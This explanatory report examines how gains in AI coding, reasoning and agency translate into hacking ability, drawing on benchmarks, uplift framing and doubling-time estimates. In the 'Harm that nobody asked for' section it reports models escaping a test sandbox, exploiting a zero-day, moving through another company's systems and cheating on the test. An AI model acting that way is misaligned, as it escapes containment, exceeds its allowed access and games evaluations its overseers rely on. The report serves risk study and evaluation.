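# How general progress in AI feeds cybercrime and other misuse

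## What lies between an AI capability and a crime?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, code and other data and can then do many kinds of work, from translating a letter to writing software. Successive generations have become better at programming and reasoning, and can work longer without supervision. People who break into computer systems need much the same skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the danger from AI has become real fastest in cybercrime. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and developers train their models heavily on code.

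General capability is how well a model performs overall across many kinds of task. Researchers usually estimate it by combining many test scores. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Several things have to happen before a rise in general capability leads to misuse, and most disputes about AI and crime are about one of them.

### One skill, two uses

An ability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a model reviews the code of a program for running online shops and finds that a certain kind of order form makes the program reveal other customers' records. If the program's maker asked for the review, it can use the finding to fix the code and send the fix, called a patch, to every shop. A thief who asked for the same review could use the finding to get into every shop that uses the program. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body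 of AI developers, gives a similar example in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and calls the use of language models for cybersecurity "inherently dual use".

Something close to this happened in October 2026 to PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI models found two critical flaws in it (before attackers did, according to OpenAI) and that PHP's developers rushed out patches. Website owners around the world hurried to install them, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). Yet *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patches were out. Those attempts do not show that the attackers had AI, because a competent person could have worked from the demonstrations of how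 to use the flaws that were appearing at about the same time.

Security workers faced the same problem before AI models could read code. In penetration testing, experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points before criminals do. A tool that does this well for an authorised tester works equally well for a criminal. AI widens the problem because the same model may find the flaw in the shop program and write the shop's advertising.

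### Flaws, exploits and agents

The flaw in the shop program is a vulnerability, which is a weakness in software or its setup that lets an attacker make the software do something its owner did not allow. CERT/CC quotes definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, that also include weak security procedures and internal controls, so a vulnerability need not be a programming mistake. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, and a model may succeed at the first but fail at the second.

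A vulnerability is called a zero-day while its maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it and no patch exists. After disclosure it normally receives an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to CVE Program's *About CVE*. The catalogue dates from 1999, according to NIST, and CVE Program counts more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries that assign the entries. The two PHP flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. An entry does not mean that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. Thieves can still use a listed flaw on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

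*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, defines an agent as an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight. A model that only answers questions can tell its user where the flaw in the shop program probably lies, while an agent can open the files, run the program, see that its guess was wrong and try another. Developers turn a model into an agent by building a scaffold of code and tools around it. The scaffold can considerably change the score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. The report notes that outsiders have reportedly used better scaffolds to draw stronger hacking skills out of some models than tests before release had measured.

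An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters on the developer's own computers and can monitor how customers use the model.

### The stages of an attack

A thief who knows about the flaw in the shop program has solved one of many problems. The usual reference for the others is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE updates from real cases. It groups that behaviour under fifteen "tactics", each a goal the attacker has at some point in the operation.

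| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
| Resource development | The means to carry it out |
| Initial access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code there |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| Privilege escalation | Higher permissions |
| Stealth | To pass for normal activity |
| Defense impairment | To break the defenders' security tools, or their trust in them |
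| Credential access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | A picture of how the network is laid out |
| Lateral movement | To reach other machines in it |
| Collection | The data worth taking |
| Command and control | Contact with the captured machines |
| Exfiltration | To get the data out |
| Impact | To alter, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

The tactics follow the order of a typical intrusion, though real ones skip stages and double back. Older descriptions list fourteen tactics because "Defense Evasion" was a single tactic until April 2026, when a new version split it into stealth and defense impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE notes that the October version added techniques that rely on AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Some writers prefer the Cyberattack Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin, which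 has seven stages.

The flaw in the shop program helps mainly with initial access. That may be nearly all the thief needs if the customers' records are on the machine the thief enters. If the thief wants to shut down the company that owns the shop and demand a ransom, most of the steps in the table remain.

### Five links

Between a model's ability and a victim's loss there is a chain of five links:

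1. **Capability:** a model can do the task.
2. **Access:** someone who means harm can use that model.
3. **Adoption:** that person takes it up in place of older methods.
4. **Success:** an attack made with it works.
5. **Harm:** the successful attack costs somebody something.

Any of the five can fail. They can also reinforce one another, which is easier to see with numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of risk from four factors:

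expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the damage doubles to $20 million. If AI also lets each gang make twice as many attempts, the damage reaches $40 million. If potential victims then patch faster and bring the success rate back down to 5%, the damage falls to $20 million, still double the original because of the extra attempts. If the gangs never adopt AI, the damage stays at $10 million, however capable the AI is.

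An attack succeeds only if several steps go right, so how much AI raises the chance of success depends on which step it improves. If an attack has five independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time. A model that makes one of those steps certain raises the total only to 41%. But if one step has only a 5% chance of working, the whole attack works about 2% of the time, and a model that raises that step to 80% makes success sixteen times as likely. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, call such a step a bottleneck. They argue that the main danger lies in AI making tasks easy that used to be slow, expensive or out of reach for a less skilled attacker.

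The bottleneck depends on the attacker. CSIS pictures each attacker on a ladder whose lower rungs are money, expertise, staff and infrastructure. Some attackers already have more of these rungs than others, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model may therefore be enough for a well-equipped gang to reach its goal but still leave a beginner far below it.

Murray and colleagues estimated their four factors for nine kinds of attack, using the judgement of security experts and of language models playing experts. In seven of the nine, 2025 AI raised the estimated damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These estimates are structured opinions about what benchmark scores imply. Their uncertainty is wide, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The breakdown into factors is more useful than the totals because it lets people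 who disagree identify which factor they disagree about.

### Which evidence bears on which link

Some tests of AI capability are benchmarks of single skills. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. Some evaluators also report a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Scores come out too high if the model saw the answers in training, and too low if the testers failed to draw out what it can do. A good result on one test may also not carry over to a harder one. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as the best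 public stand-in for autonomous attack ability, but adds that they do not directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed.

The evidence on access and adoption comes mostly from incident reports and studies of criminals themselves. Developers can train a model to refuse, close the accounts of known offenders or sell their most capable security products only to organisations they have vetted. They can't enforce any of these measures on an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machine. Even criminals with access to a capable model may not use it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of the cybercrime underground from March 2026, found that generative AI had caused very little real disruption to the underground's low-level core. Those who did use AI mostly used ordinary commercial products, and there were encouraging signs that the products' safeguards and economic saturation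 were both having an effect. This is good evidence that adoption can lag well behind capability, but the study predates the stronger models of later in 2026, so we can't tell from it how long the lag lasts.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other tools available. An uplift study measures it by giving people the same task with and without the model. This evidence is closer to the success link than a benchmark result is, because it includes a person using the model, but researchers still choose the task. A real attack also needs a victim within reach. According to IEEE, the engineers' association, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker can exploit it and has a path to it. A shop that has installed the patch has closed that path, however capable the attacker's model is.

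Crime statistics have the opposite weakness to tests. They count real losses but seldom show what caused them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends starting from estimates of total damage, not from reported losses alone, and one reason to do so is that many victims never report a loss. A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated, and Bengio and colleagues find that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to determine the cause with confidence.

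No single kind of evidence covers every step from an AI capability to a crime. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, lists tracing the causal links from particular capabilities to observed effects on society as work still to be done. One obstacle it names is that records of past operations are hard to compare, because they are scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and commercial intelligence products that describe the operations in different ways.

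### Harm that nobody asked for

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a zero-day vulnerability, gained higher permissions, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No criminal directed the models, which did harm while pursuing a goal that their operators had not intended.

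Researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Misuse can happen without misalignment, because a model that gives the thief a way into the shop program is doing what its user asked. The two problems need different remedies. Vetting customers and closing accounts can stop a thief but would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, which called for better containment and training.

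The chain is also shorter when an AI causes harm that nobody asked for. The harm depends on the same capability, but nobody with bad intentions has to obtain the model or decide to use it. The Hugging Face case is therefore strong evidence of what AI agents can do to a real company's systems, but it doesn't show how many criminals have such agents or want them.

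## Why does better coding and reasoning make a model better at hacking?

A large part of hacking is ordinary programming work. To find the flaw in the shop program, someone has to read other people's code, work out what it does with an unusual order form, run it to check, and try again if the guess was wrong. Fixing bugs involves much the same steps, so a model that gets better at fixing bugs will probably get better at finding ways to break in. Models have also become more reliable on long tasks and better at using software tools, and users can run a model on one problem for hours or run hundreds of copies of it.

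### Skills that hackers share with programmers

The April 2025 version of Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lists hacking skills that AI models might have. Irregular, a company that tests models for these skills, left general coding off the list. It thought coding and hacking skills in AI systems were probably highly correlated, but it saw no good way to draw a boundary between them, since one could argue that English matters for hacking too. It also found that hacking tests already involve a good deal of coding. For example, a capable model given a pile of network recordings, logs and settings files will write a program to sort through them. Irregular left out planning and coordination because they are not specific to hacking, although it found that weakness in them commonly holds AI systems back.

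Irregular kept malware writing on the list because, in the company's experience, it is distinct enough from general coding to test separately, though the two overlap heavily. A model that gets better at coding therefore gets better at much of malware writing, but not necessarily all of it. This is the judgement of people who run such tests, not a measurement.

A model searches for security flaws by much the same steps a programmer uses to debug. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tested a new general-purpose model in early 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Typically the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and added extra code to show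 what was happening inside. It repeated this until it had a bug report or decided there was no bug.

Reasoning matters most for flaws that involve no obvious slip. A login page can run exactly as its programmer wrote it and still let in a visitor without a password. Automatic tools are bad at finding such flaws because the program never does anything they could recognise as forbidden. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it actually does. The oldest flaw the model found, since patched, had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It came from two errors. The first was normally harmless, but it made possible a seemingly impossible condition, the only one under which the second could do damage. To find the flaw, the model had to trace cause and effect through code that many people had already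 checked.

Models do not gain the skills shared by coding and hacking all at once. A month before Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic wrote that the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Building a working exploit takes more steps than finding the flaw.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the simulated one in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32.

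| Success rate per step | All 32 steps succeed | Average steps completed before a failure or the end | Length of task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 23 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 27 | 69 steps |

A model that goes from 90% to 98% gains eight points on a test of single steps. Its chance of completing the attack becomes fifteen times as high. Somebody who counts only completed attacks would see almost nothing happen while the model improved from 80% to 90%, and would then see the next version succeed half the time. That looks like a sudden new ability, though the model has only gone on making fewer mistakes. (Whether the gain was small depends on what one counts: successes per step rose by less than a tenth, while errors fell by four fifths.)

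The average number of steps completed rises much more evenly, so testers who give credit for partial progress get an earlier warning than those who wait for a complete attack. The last column is a rough version of a time horizon. Near the top of the table, halving the errors doubles the length of the task that a model can finish half the time. Actual time horizons are less regular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls them inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

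### Retries and dead ends

The arithmetic treats any failed step as the end of the attack, but an agent that sees an error message can often try again. If each attempt at a step works 90% of the time and the agent can retry a failed step once, the step works 99% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 72% of the time instead of 3%. So a model can gain as much from noticing its mistakes as from making fewer of them. Retrying helps this much only if the agent recognises the failure, the failure does no lasting damage, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

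The last condition fails when the agent lacks a skill that one step requires. Take an attack in which 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds only 5% of the time. The whole attack works in about 4% of attempts, nearly the same as an attack with 32 steps at 90%. Allowing one retry per step raises the success rate to 72% for the attack with equally reliable steps, but only to about 10% for the attack with one weak step. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to succeeding, and telling them apart requires looking at where they fail.

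Mistakes can also spoil the steps that follow them. Irregular built a test called CyScenarioBench to study attacks in which later stages depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, lists the failures that the test exposes: the agent loses track of what it was doing, takes the wrong branch, plans itself into a dead end or troubleshoots badly. An agent that booked travel or reorganised a company's files would fail in the same ways, so a developer who fixed these faults for those customers would also make the model better at hacking.

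In one test of exploit-building, prompting a model to keep trying helped only slightly. Anthropic let Opus 5 make a single uninterrupted attempt at each problem. In a second version of the test, whenever the model stopped early without complete success, the surrounding software prompted it to continue. The average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 possible stages of progress. The gain may have been small because the model was already retrying within its first attempt, or because it lacked the skill to get further. The document reporting this test also includes a result from AISI that suggests some steps are harder than others. On one simulated network, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model, but never finished.

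### Tools

In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why attacks by AI agents have become more common. She says developers have improved the models' coding, which has made them much better at analysing large volumes of code, and the models can now use other software to complete a task.

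To use a software tool, a model usually has to write its instructions in an exact format, and a misplaced bracket can stop the work. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an openly released family of models from Switzerland, the security company Orange Cyberdefense found the model of limited use for attacks. It performed well below other common open-weight models and did not follow the required formats reliably enough to automate an attack. Filling in invoices or updating a database requires the same reliability, so a developer who fixed this weakness for business customers would also remove an obstacle for attackers.

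Models can also use tools to find out when they are wrong. Language models sometimes report bugs that do not exist, and a person who has to check hundreds of such reports gains little from them. For flaws in how a program handles its memory, however, standard testing software shows whether the program really misbehaved. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs of this kind found by Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. Hacking resembles coding and mathematics in that a model can check its results, so it can make many bad guesses and keep only the good one. It has no such check when trying to persuade a particular employee to hand over a password.

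### More computation per task

When a machine can check the results, a user can improve the odds of success by paying for more runs of the model. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, with different runs looking at different files. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

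In a hypothetical example, a model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a serious flaw on each run, so 1,000 runs will find at least one about 63% of the time. A better model with a one in 200 chance still fails on nearly every run, but it needs only 200 runs to reach the same 63%, at a fifth of the cost if the price per run stays the same. A buyer who still pays for 1,000 runs will find a flaw more than 99% of the time.

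Extra runs help most against defences that deter attackers by adding slow, tedious work rather than by blocking them outright. Carlini and colleagues expect these defences to weaken, because models get through tedious work quickly, and expect measures that set up a real barrier to hold up better. Even after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, their model could not exploit any of the flaws it had found that an attacker could reach over a network, because of the kernel's layered defences. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine and tried to gain full control.

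### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues wrote of the model's hacking skills that the company "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They wrote that the skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

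The researchers' broadest comparison used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that keeps testing widely used software by feeding it random input. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters a program. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. The older models in the comparison were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

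| Worst crash achieved | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 in all |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1, at tier 3 | A handful |
| Tier 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

At the lowest tier, Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as the older models. At the highest tier, the older models had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten, all on fully patched software. This is what we would expect if the higher tiers need more steps to go right in a row. Ten successes is a low rate, about one in 700 entry points, but the model had only one try at each entry point.

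A second comparison showed a larger jump. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

### Did the skill really come from general training?

The statement about training comes from the developer, which knows what went into the model but has a commercial interest in how people see it. The statement is also narrower than it may sound, because developers train general models on huge amounts of public text and code, including bug reports, patches, security lectures and accounts of old attacks. A model can learn a great deal about hacking from these without anybody setting out to teach it. Carlini and colleagues correctly argue that a flaw nobody knew about cannot have been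 in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. But it may still have learned how to look for flaws from what people have written about finding them.

Opus 5 is a better test. Willison, a programmer who blogs about new models, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company said it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This claim about what went into the training is firmer than one about what the company meant to produce. If it is true, the difference between the two models shows what general improvement can do by itself. Anthropic published scores for both, with safeguards switched off, alongside those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

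| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source crash test: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source crash test: complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress, of 250 trials | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: working exploits, of 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

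(The crash test in this table used about 830 entry points where a crash was known to be possible, so its percentages cannot be set beside the April figures.)

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, every score rose, and the number of complete Chrome exploits went from 2 to 99. This is the strongest public support for Anthropic's claim, although it still depends on the company's own account of its training. General improvement, along with whatever security material the ordinary training data contained, was enough to make the model much better at hacking.

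The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gives some evidence that general ability may not fully explain hacking skill. The two are almost equal at finding flaws, but in the Firefox test Opus 5 turned 60% of its promising starts into working exploits and Mythos 5 turned 98%. The two models score about the same on many general tests, so overall ability does not obviously account for the gap. Training aimed at exploits could account for it, as could a difference in reliability that shows up only on the longest tasks, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 calls it the most capable model the company had trained up to June. The scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. AISI, however, judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside. Those simulated networks have outdated software and reused passwords,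 so an agent may get through them without building many original exploits.

Anthropic has also experimented with reducing a model's hacking abilities while leaving its other abilities alone, according to the technology news site ITPro. It did this while training Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the model's documentation, described it as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general and similar to it in hacking. This is consistent with partial success, but nobody can say how much the experiment contributed without an ordinarily trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison. If the experiment did limit hacking ability, it did so only briefly, since Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities by July.

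The opposite test would compare a model's hacking scores before and after its developer tuned it for security work, if the developer published both. A large rise would mean that general training leaves much of the skill unlearned, while a small rise would mean that a model good at programming already has most of the skill it needs for hacking. Comparing a tuned model with another company's general model does not settle the question, because the two differ in too many other ways.

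### Leaving the security material out

If a model's hacking skill came mainly from text about hacking, developers could remove the skill by leaving that text out of the training data. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, tried something similar with a model called Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company kept operational attack material out of the training data, including collections of exploits, malware source code and accounts of attackers' methods. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests about hacking.

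Reflection then gave Beam 50 hacking challenges from Irregular. The challenges are not public, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. It could run up to 1,000 commands per challenge to find a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. None of the open-weight models in the comparison solved more than 6 of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam solved the second-highest number among them. It failed the only expert challenge. The best two models solved 31 of the 50. Beam did better than the other Western open models but worse than the leading open models.

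Beam can do routine hacking even though Reflection, its developer, says it left exploit collections out of the training data, probably because of the rest of its training. Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agent work, and trained it extensively in software engineering and in operating a computer by typed commands, which is also how Beam attacked the hacking challenges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that a stronger scaffold could raise its score materially.

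Beam is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it isn't clear how much security material the company removed. For the first and largest stage of training, the report lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for particular harms to future models, so general writing about security may well have stayed in. Reflection also didn't report scores for a version of Beam trained with the attack material, so we can't tell how much excluding it weakened the model. The steep fall in scores from easy challenges to hard ones doesn't help measure that effect, since the other models showed the same fall.

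Controlled experiments exist for medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical passages from the training data of a series of models and compared them with unfiltered ones. On medical text, the largest filtered models performed as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, and they lost little ability elsewhere. Someone who downloads a model may try to restore the knowledge with further training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made this harder by suppressing medical knowledge during training. At the model size reported, catching up with an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar filter for documents about biological threats.

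These methods work on subjects that a filter can recognise and a model can do without. Collections of exploits and lists of attackers' tricks are recognisable documents, and a developer could remove them with little effect on ordinary customers. That might slow a model down at exploitation, where Opus 5 also lags. But the ability to read unfamiliar code and work out why it goes wrong comes from all the programming material, and it is a large part of what customers pay for. To stop a model from finding the flaw in the shop program, a developer would have to make it worse at reading the program, and then the shop could not use it to fix the flaw.

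## How closely do hacking scores follow general ability?

Since late 2024, the best AI models have improved on hacking tests about as fast as on software tests. This would be expected if both scores depend on the same general ability, but any two scores that rise every year will look related. Comparing models released at about the same time gives better evidence, and in those comparisons hacking scores follow general ability less closely.

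### How testers estimate a time horizon

A time horizon sums up many test results as a length of time. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for models going back to 2019. Testers collect tasks of very different lengths and find out how long a human expert needs for each. A model then attempts all of them, and the testers fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which can be written like this:

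chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h = 2 hours and k = 1 would succeed on half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore two hours at the 50% level and half an hour at the 80% level, so a reader who mistakes one level for the other will misjudge the horizon by a factor of four.

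The testers then plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. This gives the doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

### AISI's estimates

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies the method to a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses the 80% level, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable from year to year. AISI estimates that, in this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

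In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The estimate depends on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one AISI leaves out.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The size of the gap is hard to measure because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A model with a 15-hour horizon could get the same results on these tasks as one with a 150-hour horizon. AISI also has only a few human timings for those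 six tasks. It said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tests, also at the 80% level and over about the same period.

### The token limit affects the trend too

The 4.7 months and the 4.2 months look like nearly the same speed, but the hacking figure depends on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, repeated the hacking estimates with 50 million tokens per task. For the best models of the time, the 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. (Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the set, so that number extends the curve past the data.)

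The larger limit also made progress look faster. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, a trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 8 months to 5 months.

The reason is that longer tasks use more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found the same pattern in both. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks where the newest models would have outperformed older models. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

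With a higher limit, hacking might therefore appear to be improving faster than software engineering, unless the software figure changed too. The similar cost pattern is modest evidence that the two kinds of task make similar demands on a model, and it doesn't depend on release dates as the doubling times do.

### A separate estimate from Lyptus

Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, published its own hacking horizons in April 2026, and Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. It found that horizons doubled every 9.8 months for leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The best two models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were both above the trend, succeeding half the time on tasks that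 take experts 3.1 and 3.2 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus allowed these models two million tokens.

| Tests | Models | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, AISI's November 2025 estimate | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, AISI's February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
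| Software, METR's tests as analysed by AISI | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Hacking, Lyptus | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Both groups found that progress in hacking sped up, and they roughly agree on the recent pace. The horizons are much less comparable. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a first study by Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, in mid-2025, found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes for the best models. Going from 6 minutes to the later study's 3.2 hours takes five doublings. If the models had improved that much in the roughly ten months between the two studies, their horizon would have doubled every two months, far faster than either study's trend. Most of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. *Extending cyber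 task horizons* (2025), in which Peters announced the larger study, lists weaknesses of the first, including that it gave models only one attempt at each task.

The newer study also has limits. Lyptus Research wrote on a funding page that its tasks "would certainly be saturated at higher token budgets", meaning that the best models would solve nearly all of them. Joel Becker, who recommended the grant, thought the work compared well with AISI's but guessed that the most recent models would solve every task.

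Even if every number in the table were exact, the table would be weak evidence about whether hacking depends on general ability. Each doubling time summarizes a whole group of models as one slope, so a match between two slopes is only one agreement and could be a coincidence. We need to compare individual models to find out whether those with higher general ability also tend to be better at hacking.

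### A single scale for general ability

The research group Epoch AI tries to measure general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all 41, so Epoch borrows a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core of it:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

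C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the score responds to capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, a model at 150 should score 73%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. The first ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 23 percentage points and the second by 15, so raw scores are a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

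The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

Summarising a model's general ability in a single number makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in much the same order. To check this, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Epoch sorted 15 benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Rankings on a maths benchmark, for example, therefore predict rankings on a coding benchmark nearly as well as another coding benchmark would.

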